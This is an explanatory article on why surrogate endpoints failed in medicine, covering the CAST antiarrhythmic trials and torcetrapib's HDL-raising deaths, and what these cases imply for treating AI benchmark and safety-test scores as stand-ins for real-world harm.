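# Failed surrogate endpoints in medicine and what they imply for AI benchmark scores

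## What is a surrogate endpoint, and what is its counterpart in AI evaluation?

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that medical researchers use in place of the result patients care about. For example, they may measure blood pressure instead of strokes, or tumour growth instead of deaths from cancer. Surrogates give results sooner, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relied on them to approve 45 percent of new drugs between 2010 and 2012. But a drug can improve a surrogate and still harm patients. Drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats increased deaths in a trial called CAST, and years later torcetrapib, a pill that raised "good" cholesterol, also increased deaths.

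People who test AI systems make a similar substitution. They score a system on a fixed set of questions or tasks, called a benchmark, and treat the score as a sign of how much good or harm the system will do. Since 2025, several researchers have compared the two practices.

### Outcome, surrogate, correlate

The outcome is what people ultimately care about, which in medicine means how patients feel and function and whether they survive. An intervention is whatever researchers want to evaluate, such as a drug or an operation, and the standard method is a randomised trial. Researchers randomly assign patients to the treatment or to a comparison, often a placebo. Random assignment roughly balances age, wealth, severity of illness and unrecorded traits between the two groups. If the treated group then has fewer deaths, by more than chance can explain, the treatment is the likely reason. The trial's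 endpoint is the quantity that researchers compare between the groups.

*A regulatory authority's opinion about surrogate endpoints* (1995) defines a surrogate endpoint as a laboratory measurement or physical sign that substitutes for an endpoint that directly measures how a patient feels, functions or survives. Later writers keep returning to this definition by Robert Temple, for decades a senior official at the FDA. It also requires that the changes a therapy produces in the surrogate reflect changes in the endpoint that matters. This condition is easy to overlook, and most of the trouble with surrogates comes from overlooking it. A measurement can reliably differ between sick and healthy people and still fail the condition, because the condition concerns changes that a therapy causes.

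Thomas Fleming and David DeMets wrote in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (1996) that "a correlate does not a surrogate make." A correlate is anything associated with the outcome across people. For example, heavy smokers often have yellow fingers, and people with yellow fingers get more lung cancer than people without, so the stain would help a doctor who knew nothing else about a patient to predict the risk. But removing the stain doesn't prevent cancer, because smoking causes both.

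Giving up smoking would also fade the stain, and it would lower the risk of cancer. Whether a measurement is a good surrogate therefore depends on the intervention as much as on the measurement. The FDA warns that some therapies have improved a validated surrogate and still turned out to be useless or harmful, usually because they had other effects that the surrogate did not reflect.

### Why researchers use surrogates anyway

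Trials that wait for outcomes such as death are large, long and expensive. If 2 percent of untreated patients die within a year and a new drug would reduce that to 1.5 percent, researchers need almost 11,000 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5 percent risk of a false positive. If the same drug shifts a blood measurement by half a standard deviation (half of the typical spread between patients), about 63 patients per group are enough to detect the shift.

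Surrogate endpoints can also shorten trials. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* pools eight trials, with 21,480 patients, of treatments for an early form of breast cancer. It took about six years for a fifth of the patients to relapse or die, and about thirteen for a fifth of them to die, so a trial that counts relapses as well as deaths can finish in roughly half the time. *From Signal to Certainty* gives a median cost of about $19 million for a pivotal trial, the kind on which a regulator bases its approval. The cost is $77.2 million for trials with more than 1,000 participants and $5.9 million for those with 100 or fewer. The Institute for Progress' *Proxy Praxis* (2025) adds that delay costs companies money too, because they file patents long before approval and each extra year of testing uses up a year of protected sales.

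The time saved can be smaller. In cancer trials, measuring the time until a tumour grew instead of survival saved a median of only about 11 months, according to *An urgent call to raise the bar in oncology*. Surrogates have become more common even so. *Assessment of Clinical Trials Supporting US Food and Drug Administration Approval* (Zhang, Puthumana and colleagues, 2020) examined 795 pivotal trials. Surrogates were the main endpoint in 48 percent of the trials behind approvals in 1995–1997 and in 59 percent two decades later, while the share with a direct clinical endpoint fell from 44 to 23 percent.

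The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary, sorts surrogates into three levels. A validated surrogate has strong clinical data showing that an effect on it predicts a specific benefit. A "reasonably likely" surrogate has a good biological or epidemiological argument behind it but not enough clinical data. The FDA accepts such surrogates for some serious diseases and has required companies to run an outcome trial after approval. A candidate surrogate is still under evaluation.

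### The counterpart in AI

Each of the medical terms has a fairly natural partner.

| | Medicine | AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Death, stroke, disability | Harm in the world, such as money stolen or an attack that succeeds |
| Surrogate | Cholesterol level, blood pressure, tumour growth | Score on a benchmark or other test |
| Intervention | A drug | A model update, or a safeguard such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests |
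| Direct experiment | Randomised trial that counts deaths or illness | A/B test or uplift study |

In an A/B test, a company gives a random part of its users the new version of a product and compares what happens. An uplift study compares what people achieve with and without an AI system. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) explains that safety researchers mostly care about uplift for people who want to cause harm, for instance with biological or chemical weapons. Neither experiment quite matches the medical entry in the last row. It would be unethical to give a dangerous system to half of a group of would-be attackers and measure the resulting harm, so even a good uplift study measures success at a harmless stand-in task.

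AI evaluators use benchmark scores for the same reasons that medical researchers use surrogates, and the reasons are stronger in AI because the worst harms are rare and a benchmark takes hours. But the chain from score to outcome is longer. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes a "proxy of a proxy", in which benchmark designers first turn an abstract idea such as safety into a set of prompts, and then reduce the model's replies to a number. The paper reports that 68 percent of the safety benchmarks it surveyed test only single, isolated exchanges, and it criticizes the lack of calibration between such scores and what happens in the field. Under the FDA's glossary, a typical AI safety score would probably count as a candidate surrogate at best.

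### One score, two uses

Analysts use a score in two ways that are easy to confuse. One is to predict harm from a model's capability. If a model answers most questions on a virology test, for example, they infer that it could probably help somebody misuse a virus. The other is to infer from a change in the score that an intervention reduced harm. If a model gives fewer dangerous answers on the test after its developer adds a safeguard, they conclude that the world is safer by about the same amount.

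Medicine distinguishes prognostic biomarkers, such as yellow fingers from smoking, which identify patients who will probably get worse, from surrogate endpoints, which show whether a treatment worked. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) draws the same distinction for AI products. Developers usually check a test by asking whether its automatic grader agrees with human graders, or whether it ranks models as people would. Neither check shows whether prompt or model changes that raise the score also improve outcomes for users. Schultzberg argues that showing this requires a record of many past changes, with the effects on both the score and user outcomes measured for each.

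The failed drugs bear directly on the second use. They showed that a treatment can change a surrogate without changing the outcome, but not that the surrogate was a bad predictor in untreated patients. By extension, they also bear on the first use. An analyst who has learned from older models how scores relate to danger applies that relation to a new model, which a developer has changed in some way. If the developer only ran more of the same training, the relation may well still hold. If the developer trained the model on questions resembling the test, the score rose in a way that it did not in the older models, and the prediction now relies on a change in the score, as the second use does.

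### Two ways to be wrong

A score can give false reassurance by suggesting less harm than there is, or false alarm by suggesting more. The drug disasters were mostly cases of false reassurance, in which heartbeats steadied or cholesterol improved, doctors were encouraged, and patients died. The imbalance is partly due to which errors get noticed. When a company abandons a drug because the surrogate did not improve, nobody runs the outcome trial, so nobody learns whether the drug would have worked. Schultzberg describes the same problem in software, where a team that drops or releases changes based on the score alone stops collecting the data that would expose its mistakes. The suggested remedy is to send a random sample of those changes to an A/B test anyway.

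Schultzberg also puts the two errors into symbols. Let $X$ be the measured change in the score and $\tau_Y$ the true effect on users, with positive values good. Releasing a change is a mistake with probability $P(\tau_Y \le 0 \mid X = x)$, and dropping it is a mistake with probability $P(\tau_Y > 0 \mid X = x)$. In the paper's made-up example of a customer-support chatbot, the true effects on the score explain 60 percent of the variation in the true effects on users, which is a strong relation. Without a score, a change has a 43 percent chance of having no effect or harming users. If the score rises by two percentage points, applying the paper's formula still gives a chance of about 19 percent. The team would need a rise of nearly four points to reduce it to 5 percent.

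A gap between test scores and real-world results can make a high score either falsely reassuring or a false alarm, depending on what the test measures. In *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) re-analysed a study in which chatbots, given complete written cases, named the right medical condition 95 percent of the time. Members of the public who consulted the chatbots named the right condition 34 percent of the time, no better than people without them. The high score is therefore falsely reassuring if the chatbot is meant to give medical advice. If the test had measured knowledge useful to a poisoner, the high score would have been a false alarm, because people would have got much less out of the chatbot than it knew.

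### Where a score enters a risk model

A quantitative risk model calculates expected harm from estimates about the world. A simple one for cybercrime multiplies the number of attacks attempted in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the average loss when it does. With invented figures of 1,000 attempts, a 2 percent success rate and an average loss of $500,000, the expected loss is $10 million a year. Inputs like these are called harm parameters. Nobody has observed the success rate for attackers using an AI model released last week, so an analyst has to estimate it, and the benchmark score is often the most recent evidence available. If the developer then adds a safeguard that halves the AI model's score on a hacking test, and the analyst halves the success rate to match, the predicted loss falls to $5 million a year, whether or not the safeguard has hindered any criminals.

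A score can also be used as evidence to update a prior belief. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works this out for a test of 520 harmful prompts on which a model gives no harmful reply. Suppose an analyst thinks the model's true rate of harmful replies is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000. The clean result multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.77, so the analyst's probability for it drops only from 50 to about 44 percent. If the two candidate rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the same result lowers it to about 7 percent. This arithmetic accounts for luck in sampling, but it only updates beliefs about the rate of harmful replies under the test's own scoring rule. A surrogate can still fail in the step from that rate to harm in the world.

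### Who has made the comparison

*Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI testing should learn from how regulators test drugs, cars and aircraft. Work from 2026 draws specifically on the theory of surrogates. Kaur takes from it the condition that a proxy supports claims about an outcome only if it predicts that outcome in the population concerned. Raman and colleagues use it to propose testing medical AI in stages, like the phases of a drug trial. They propose that when a proxy turns out to differ from the clinical outcome, testers should measure the outcome directly or find a valid proxy.

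*Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls ratings of how an AI agent goes about its work surrogates "in exactly this sense". The researchers had agents write tests to catch known software bugs, asked other models to rate the work, and then checked the results against the real bug fixes, which neither agents nor raters had seen. Adding the largest rater's ratings somewhat improved predictions based on the agent's test result and cost. Ratings from four smaller raters brought no detectable improvement. This is evidence about prediction, the first use, because nobody altered the agents to see whether a higher rating brought better work. Schultzberg studied 183 changes from an archive of headline experiments by the news site Upworthy. The scores were so weakly related to readers' responses that the proposed rule sent every change to an A/B test.

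Headlines and bug tests are very different from fraud or poisoning, and none of these papers measured whether a change that improves a safety score also reduces harm. Their argument is an analogy with medical trials in which researchers recorded both the surrogate and deaths. The analogy holds only to the extent that the causes of the surrogates' failures have counterparts in AI. Fleming and DeMets sorted those causes into four causal diagrams, so we can check the analogy one mechanism at a time.

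## Why did drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats increase deaths?

In the 1980s, many cardiologists thought they could prevent deaths among heart attack survivors by suppressing extra heartbeats. These beats start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers, before the next normal beat is due. Many patients barely noticed them, but survivors who had them were almost four times as likely to die of heart disease. These deaths often happened within minutes, when the heart's rhythm collapsed. Three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed the extra beats very well. Fleming and DeMets report that more than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took them.

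The evidence that these drugs helped patients was weak, although Mike Lauer, a cardiologist, recalls in NIH's *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018) that the benefit seemed obvious and that many doctors considered a placebo trial unethical. Beta blockers reduced deaths after heart attacks, but nobody knew whether they did so by steadying the heart's rhythm. A pilot study that began in 1982 compared four drugs with placebo in 500 patients, too few to show an effect on deaths. The pharmaceutical industry's data on encainide and flecainide covered more than 3,000 patients, but Pratt and Moye (1990) point out in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* that the data contained no sign that the drugs would increase deaths. Without a comparison group, doctors can easily miss a lethal drug in such data. If 8 in 100 patients with damaged hearts die within a year, doctors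 will blame the heart attacks unless they can see that only 3 or 4 in 100 die without the drug.

### A trial of patients whose drug had already worked

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began enrolling patients in June 1987, with US government funding. Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a copy of the registry entry, lists a target of 4,400 patients at 27 centres. Patients needed to have at least six extra beats an hour on a portable heart monitor, with mild symptoms or none. Their ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the left ventricle that each beat pumps out, could be at most 55 percent within 90 days of a heart attack and 40 percent after that.

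Each patient began with a run-in, during which doctors openly tried the drugs and adjusted the dose. According to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, the official description of the trial, a drug had to remove at least 80 percent of the extra beats and 90 percent of the short bursts of rapid beats. By the end of March 1989, 2,309 patients had entered the run-in, and a drug had met this standard in 1,727 of them (75 percent). The researchers randomly assigned those patients either to stay on the drug that had suppressed their irregular beats or to take a matching placebo. Neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking which.

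The drugs had therefore already suppressed irregular heartbeats in everyone randomised in CAST. In an ordinary trial, a lack of benefit could have been blamed on the drugs failing to suppress enough beats in enough patients, but that explanation was not available here. The run-in also favoured the drugs, because patients who immediately reacted badly to them were never randomised.

In April 1989 the trial's safety board was surprised to find in the interim data that the drugs were increasing deaths. *Preliminary report* (1989) records that 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, against 22 of 725 on placebo. The researchers stopped both drugs. Journal Watch, a digest for doctors, gives the final totals as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, after a mean follow-up of 10 months.

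| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia (a failure of the heart's rhythm) | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

On the drugs, 8.3 percent of patients died, compared with 3.5 percent on placebo. That is an excess of 4.8 percentage points, or one extra death for about every 21 patients treated. Allowing for chance alone, the excess could be roughly 2.5 to 7.2 points, and trials that stop early tend to exaggerate effects somewhat. At the placebo rate, about 26 of the 755 treated patients would have died, so the drugs probably caused about 37 of the 63 deaths, about 27 of them through arrhythmia. Denes, Gillis and colleagues (1991), in *Prevalence, characteristics and significance of ventricular premature complexes and ventricular tachycardia*, describe the 63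 cases on the drugs and the 26 on placebo as deaths or resuscitated cardiac arrests, so a few of these patients may have survived.

Fainting, heart failure, angina and non-fatal heart attacks were about as common on the drugs as on placebo, so tracking these milder events would not have revealed the danger. But 11 patients on the drugs and 3 on placebo died of shock after a new heart attack, because their hearts could no longer pump enough blood.

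### Moricizine and the second trial

Encainide and flecainide accounted for the excess deaths, so the researchers kept testing moricizine in a revised trial, CAST-II. They looked for patients at higher risk, who they thought had more to gain. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) lists the changes, which included requiring all patients to have an ejection fraction of 40 percent or less, allowing a higher dose and admitting patients with more serious arrhythmias. The most informative change was adding a blinded placebo group to the run-in.

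In the first 14 days, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine (2.6 percent) died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 (0.5 percent) who took placebo or no treatment. The researchers stopped the trial in 1991, partly because of these early deaths and partly because they calculated a less than 8 percent chance that continuing would show a survival benefit. Among patients who continued into the long-term phase, 49 on moricizine and 42 on placebo died or had a cardiac arrest because of an arrhythmia, a difference that chance easily explains. The final report called the treatment "not only ineffective but also harmful," as quoted in the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010).

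The first trial could not have measured this kind of early harm, because its run-in had no placebo group and patients killed by a drug in the first week never entered the comparison. The 4.8-point difference it found may therefore understate the deaths that encainide and flecainide caused.

### What the drugs did to the heart

A heartbeat is an electrical wave that spreads from cell to cell. When the wave reaches a cell, sodium channels in its membrane open, sodium rushes in, and the jump in voltage sets off the next cell. Flecainide and encainide block these channels. This makes stray signals less likely to spread, which is one reason extra beats disappear, but it also slows the wave that carries every normal beat.

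Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues (2026), in *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, explain why sodium-channel blockers are dangerous in heart muscle that is short of oxygen. The cells there are acidic, pass signals on poorly and already have fewer working sodium channels. A drug that blocks some of the remaining channels can make the electrical wave die out in some patches. The wave can still travel around such a patch and enter it from the far side. If the muscle where the wave started has recovered by the time it returns, the wave sets that muscle off again and keeps circling, which cardiologists call re-entry. A circling wave can drive the ventricles very fast and break up into fibrillation, in which the muscle quivers and pumps no blood.

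The speed of the wave matters because the muscle needs time to recover. If the wave travels at speed $v$ and the muscle recovers in time $T$, the loop can sustain itself only if its length $L$ satisfies

$$L > vT.$$

If the impulse travels at about 50 centimetres per second and the tissue takes about a quarter of a second to recover, the loop has to be longer than 12.5 centimetres, which hardly fits into a heart. At a third of that speed, a loop of just over 4 centimetres is enough. Flecainide also lengthens the recovery time, which makes re-entry harder, but *Narrow therapeutic index drugs* (Tamargo, Le Heuzey and Mabo, 2015) describes that effect as weaker than its slowing of the impulse.

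Cardiologists use the term proarrhythmia when a drug meant to prevent dangerous heart rhythms causes or worsens them. It is an off-pathway effect, meaning that the drug changes the outcome by a route that does not pass through the surrogate. The drugs did eliminate the extra beats on the monitor. But blocking the same channels also made the heart muscle more prone to dangerous rhythms between those beats, which a count of extra beats does not measure.

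Experiments on dogs support this account. Tamargo and colleagues review a study of two groups of dogs. In the first, researchers had briefly blocked a coronary artery, which starved part of the heart of oxygen. The second had a three-day-old infarct (an area of muscle killed by a blocked artery). In the first group, flecainide reached half its full effect in triggering dangerous rhythms at 0.75 micromoles per litre of blood plasma, which is within the range doctors aim for in patients. In the second group it took 17 micromoles, more than 20 times as much. The dangerous rhythm in the first group was usually fibrillation.

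The evidence from patients is mixed. *Interaction of baseline characteristics with the hazard of encainide, flecainide, and moricizine* (Anderson, Platia and colleagues, 1994) looked for the groups in which the drugs did the most damage. It found a hazard ratio (the death rate on the drug divided by the rate on placebo) of 7.9 after non-Q-wave infarctions and 1.8 after Q-wave infarctions, two types distinguished by electrocardiogram. Non-Q-wave infarctions tend to leave more living muscle that can run short of oxygen again, so the difference fits the theory. But the researchers compared many characteristics, and a p-value of 0.03 is not strong evidence after that many comparisons. In CAST-II the infarct type made no significant difference, while patients on diuretics fared worse with moricizine, so the moricizine deaths may have had another cause.

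*Time to arrhythmic, ischemic, and heart failure events* (Hallstrom, Anderson and colleagues, 1995) examined what happened to patients shortly before they died. The excess deaths on encainide and flecainide followed episodes of heart failure as often as episodes of oxygen shortage. Most of the excess came from additional arrhythmias, but the researchers could not identify a specific mechanism. Flecainide also weakens the heart's contraction, which might explain the deaths from shock. Re-entry in oxygen-starved muscle is still the leading explanation for most of the excess. It would explain why the deaths continued throughout the trial, since a patient's next shortage of oxygen can come at any time. However, no study has shown that re-entry killed the patients in CAST.

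If the theory is right, the danger depends on who takes the drug. About 78 percent of CAST patients entered the trial within 30 days of their heart attack, and more than a third had received no treatment to reopen their arteries. Flecainide remains a standard drug for atrial fibrillation, a disorder of the heart's upper chambers, in people whose hearts are otherwise healthy. Karakasis and colleagues argue that doctors have extended the ban too far, for example to patients with stable, well-treated coronary disease. Their evidence for that group comes mostly from records of patients whose doctors chose the drug, so it shares some of the weakness of the data from before CAST.

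### Were the easily treated patients safer anyway?

Data from the two CAST trials suggest that patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress were at lower risk to begin with. These 1,778 patients had 41 percent fewer arrhythmic deaths and cardiac arrests than the 1,173 whose extra beats were hard to suppress. They were older, but they had stronger hearts and fewer earlier heart attacks. Adjusting for such differences reduced the gap only to 34 percent, so easy suppression also went with some advantage that the adjustment did not capture. Before CAST, a doctor who saw a patient's extra beats vanish on flecainide and the patient do well might have credited the drug for this lower risk.

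Patients whose irregular heartbeats were hard to suppress most likely died more often because of a confounder, a hidden cause of both the surrogate and the outcome. Severe heart damage makes irregular heartbeats harder to suppress and death more likely. The drugs' harm might also explain part of the gap, if these patients took higher doses. A benefit from the drugs cannot explain it, because the randomised comparison showed that they increased deaths.

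A confounder of this size can make a harmful drug look good. Suppose that patients whose irregular heartbeats are hard to suppress stop taking the drug, and 10 percent of them die. If the other patients have a 41 percent lower underlying risk, 5.9 percent of them would die without the drug. If the drug raises their risk by half, 8.9 percent die. The doctor still sees fewer deaths among the patients who responded and concludes that suppression saves lives. An increase as large as the one in CAST would have shown up in this comparison, but an increase of half would not.

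Wyse, Hallstrom and colleagues' *Events in the cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial (CAST)* (1991) reports a similar difference for 318 patients who survived the run-in but did not enter the randomised stage. Most had dropped out because the drugs failed to suppress their extra beats or caused adverse events. Of the 318, 8.5 percent died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 4 percent of the patients on placebo. The difference was no longer significant when the researchers matched the 318 with placebo patients whose hearts were in a similar state.

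The run-in therefore selected patients who were already fairly safe. Pratt and Moye note that the placebo group died of arrhythmia about as rarely as patients in earlier trials who had no extra beats. Denes and colleagues found that patients with more extra beats at the start died more often on the drugs, but not on placebo. This is weak evidence against the old correlation, because there were only 26 events in the placebo group and no patients had fewer than six extra beats an hour. But it raises the possibility that the beats the drugs removed were not a sign of much danger in patients like these.

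The researchers assigned the drugs at random, so confounding cannot explain why 63 patients died with the drugs and 26 without them, though it helps explain why doctors expected a benefit.

### How many people did the drugs kill?

The FDA changed the labels of encainide and flecainide in April 1989. That October, its advisers considered two related drugs that CAST had not tested and voted seven to three to restrict their use to life-threatening arrhythmias, as The Pink Sheet's *Lilly Decabid and Knoll Rythmol Use Should Be Limited to Life-Threatening Arrhythmias* reported.

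The number of deaths the drugs caused before 1989 is disputed. Multiplying CAST's excess death rate of 4.8 percent by 200,000 users gives about 9,700 deaths a year, assuming that every user resembled the patients in CAST and took the drug for ten months. Thomas Moore, in the book *Deadly Medicine*, alleged that the new heart rhythm drugs had killed as many people as a war. Anderson, Pratt and colleagues (1997), in *Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide*, tested the allegation against national statistics. They fitted a straight line to US death rates from coronary disease between 1982 and 1991 and looked for a rise above it while the drugs were selling well. The rate fell steadily, from 126 per 100,000 people in 1985 to 110 in 1988 and 103 in 1990. It did not fall faster after CAST, when sales of the two drugs and their close relatives dropped by 75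 percent. The researchers concluded that the data ruled out an extra 6,000 to 25,000 deaths a year.

Pratt had an interest in the matter, because Moore's book attacked the approval process and Pratt had chaired the FDA's advisers at the October vote. The method also has limits. In a country of about 240 million people, 6,000 extra deaths add 2.5 per 100,000 to the death rate, which could be visible against a smooth trend, but 2,000 add less than one. Total sales of sodium-channel blockers did not grow when the new drugs arrived, which suggests that they mostly replaced older ones. If the older drugs were also killing patients, those deaths were already in the trend. One or two thousand deaths a year would be compatible with the national figures, and also with CAST if most users had healthier hearts than the patients in the trial.

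## Why did torcetrapib raise HDL cholesterol and also raise deaths?

In December 2006, Pfizer stopped a trial of torcetrapib, ten times as large as CAST, because too many patients taking the drug were dying. Torcetrapib had raised HDL cholesterol, the "good" kind, by 72 percent, and many cardiologists had expected such a rise to prevent a large share of heart attacks. Researchers have argued since then about whether torcetrapib itself was toxic or whether raising HDL doesn't help patients.

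### What an HDL reading measures

Cholesterol does not dissolve in blood, so it travels inside small particles of fat and protein. Low-density lipoprotein (LDL) carries it to the tissues. Some LDL gets stuck in artery walls and builds up into plaques, and when a plaque bursts, the clot that forms can cause a heart attack or a stroke. High-density lipoprotein (HDL) can pick up cholesterol from artery walls and return it to the liver for disposal. The HDL reading on a blood test is the amount of cholesterol that HDL particles hold at that moment. A high reading may mean that the particles are clearing a lot of cholesterol or that they are slow to unload it.

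A protein called CETP moves cholesterol from HDL to LDL, so a drug that blocks it raises HDL and lowers LDL. In early human studies, torcetrapib raised HDL by 60 to 100 percent and lowered LDL by up to 25 percent (Funder, 2009, *The Off-Target Effects of Torcetrapib*).

The case for raising HDL came mostly from comparing people whose levels already differed. *HDL in Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease* describes a Danish cohort in which people with HDL 17 mg/dL lower had 1.7 times the rate of coronary heart disease, even after adjustment for other risk factors. Blocking CETP in rabbits also raised their HDL and reduced plaque. But people who exercise, stay lean and don't smoke tend to have more HDL, and statistical adjustment rarely removes the full effect of those differences.

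The evidence for lowering LDL is much better than any that existed for raising HDL when Pfizer began its large trial. Kausik Ray, a lipid researcher at Imperial College London, says in an interview with Campbell (2026), *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray*, that lowering LDL through five different pathways has reduced cardiovascular events by about 22 percent for every 38 mg/dL. Drugs that work in five different ways are unlikely to share a helpful side effect, so the LDL reduction itself best explains the benefit.

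### The ILLUMINATE trial

The trial, called ILLUMINATE, enrolled 15,067 people aged 45 to 75 at high risk of heart attack or stroke. They all took atorvastatin, a standard LDL-lowering drug, at doses meant to keep LDL below 100 mg/dL. A random half also took 60 mg of torcetrapib a day. According to NEJM Clinician, the plan was to follow patients for an average of 4.5 years, but the trial ended after a median of 550 days.

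After a year on torcetrapib, average HDL had risen from 49 to 83 mg/dL and LDL had fallen by 25 percent. However, patients taking torcetrapib had a higher rate of major cardiovascular events (death from coronary disease, heart attack, stroke, or a hospital stay for unstable angina), with a hazard ratio of 1.25 (95 percent confidence interval 1.09 to 1.44). There were also 93 deaths from any cause with torcetrapib and 59 without it, a hazard ratio of 1.58 (1.14 to 2.19).

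That is about one extra death for every 220 patients treated, compared with one for every 21 in CAST. A trial the size of CAST would probably have missed the harm, because it would have recorded roughly nine deaths on the drug and six without it.

Systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) also rose by 5.4 mm Hg in patients on torcetrapib, about 4.5 more than in the comparison group. Potassium in their blood fell, while sodium, bicarbonate and the hormone aldosterone rose.

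Pfizer already knew from early trials that the drug raised blood pressure. Three trials alongside ILLUMINATE used ultrasound to examine the arteries. *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition for Preventing Cardiovascular Events* describes one of them, in which 900 patients with inherited high cholesterol took torcetrapib or placebo for two years on top of atorvastatin. HDL rose by 52 percent, but the drug didn't slow the thickening of the artery walls in the neck, and on a secondary measure the thickening was slightly worse. The ultrasound scans, which were also surrogates, correctly indicated that the drug would not help but gave little hint that it would increase deaths.

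### The evidence for an off-pathway effect

Aldosterone, a hormone from the adrenal glands, makes the kidneys excrete potassium and retain sodium, which raises blood pressure. The changes in the patients' blood are what a doctor would expect from too much aldosterone.

Researchers then needed to know whether torcetrapib raises aldosterone by blocking CETP. If it does, every drug that blocks CETP will have the same problem. Funder reviews experiments in which Hu and colleagues put torcetrapib on human adrenal tumour cells. After 24 and 48 hours, the cells had released about as much aldosterone as they do in response to angiotensin II, one of the body's normal triggers. Seven of the ten genes that torcetrapib activated most strongly also responded to angiotensin. Tests of related molecules showed that a compound could raise aldosterone without blocking CETP.

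Animal studies support the same conclusion. *High-Density Lipoprotein*, a 2014 review, notes that torcetrapib raised blood pressure in rats even though they have no CETP. The drug must therefore have raised it through some other mechanism.

In 2010 geneticists tested whether blocking CETP raises blood pressure in people. Some common variants of the CETP gene make the protein less active, much like a weak dose of a CETP inhibitor. The researchers compared genetic data on up to 67,687 people with trial data on 17,911. The variants raised HDL by 0.13 mmol/L (about 5 mg/dL), as much as the researchers expected from 10 mg of torcetrapib. If the drug's effect on blood pressure is proportional to the dose, 10 mg would raise systolic pressure by about 0.75 mm Hg. The variants raised it by only 0.16 mm Hg (confidence interval −0.28 to 0.60), so blocking CETP probably doesn't raise blood pressure.

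These results make a strong case that torcetrapib raised aldosterone and blood pressure off-pathway, but they don't show that this killed patients. The most direct evidence for that is the investigators' post-trial analysis. Among patients on torcetrapib, those whose potassium fell more than the median, or whose bicarbonate rose more than the median, had a higher risk of death. But this comparison wasn't randomised, and patients with failing hearts often take diuretics, which also lower potassium. Illness could therefore explain some of the pattern, much as it explained why CAST patients with stubborn extra beats died more often.

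The ILLUMINATE investigators described the mechanism of the deaths as unknown and wrote that they could not rule out harm from CETP inhibition itself. One suggestion was that HDL particles overloaded with cholesterol work badly or even promote plaque.

### Could a side effect have hidden a benefit from HDL?

If raising HDL protects the heart, we can estimate how harmful torcetrapib's side effect would have had to be to cancel the benefit.

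In the Danish cohort, a difference of 17 mg/dL in HDL went with a factor of 1.7 in risk. Torcetrapib raised HDL by 34 mg/dL, twice as much. If the relation were causal, the drug should have multiplied the risk by $1/1.7^2$, or about 0.35. The LDL reduction was at most about 25 mg/dL, which on Ray's rule multiplies the risk by about 0.85. The observed ratio was 1.25, so the factor $h$ by which the side effect raised the risk would have to satisfy

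$$0.35 \times 0.85 \times h = 1.25, \qquad h \approx 4.2.$$

If HDL has no effect on risk, the 0.35 drops out and $h$ is only about 1.5. Trials of blood pressure drugs suggest that a change of 5 mm Hg alters the rate of major cardiovascular events by about a tenth. Aldosterone can also damage the heart and arteries independently of blood pressure, so a factor of 1.5 is believable. A factor of four would make torcetrapib about as dangerous to the heart as heavy smoking, or worse.

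The 2014 review makes a similar argument with rougher numbers. It treats the 25 percent increase in cardiovascular events as an increase in deaths and adds percentages that it should multiply, but correcting these errors doesn't change its conclusion. A better objection is that 18 months is too short for cholesterol changes to have their full effect, so the factor of 4.2 is an upper limit, and ILLUMINATE could not show on its own whether raising HDL protects people. Funder ends by suggesting that HDL and LDL may both be markers of artery disease, which would make CETP inhibition a case of "shooting the messenger". This has turned out to be largely right about HDL but wrong about LDL.

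### What happened when other drugs raised HDL

After 2006, other companies kept developing CETP inhibitors that did not raise aldosterone. Researchers also tested niacin, a B vitamin that in large doses raises HDL by other means. If raising aldosterone had been torcetrapib's only problem, these drugs should have prevented many heart attacks.

The ratio in the table compares events on the drug with events in the control group, using each trial's main cardiovascular endpoint. A ratio below 1 means the drug helped. The HDL figures for the three later CETP inhibitors come from *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein (CETP) as a drug target for cardiovascular disease* (Schmidt, Hunt and colleagues, 2021), which pooled 15 trials of the four drugs.

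| Drug | Trial | Patients | Change in HDL | Ratio of events (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torcetrapib | ILLUMINATE | 15,067 | +72% | 1.25 (1.09–1.44) |
| Dalcetrapib | dal-OUTCOMES | 15,871 | +29% | 1.04 (0.93–1.16) |
| Evacetrapib | ACCELERATE | 12,092 | +132% | 1.01 (0.91–1.11) |
| Anacetrapib | REVEAL | 30,449 | +130% | 0.91 (0.85–0.97) |
| Niacin | AIM-HIGH | 3,414 | +25% (placebo +10%) | 1.02 (0.87–1.21) |
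| Niacin with laropiprant | HPS2-THRIVE | 25,673 | about +14% | 0.96 (0.90–1.03) |

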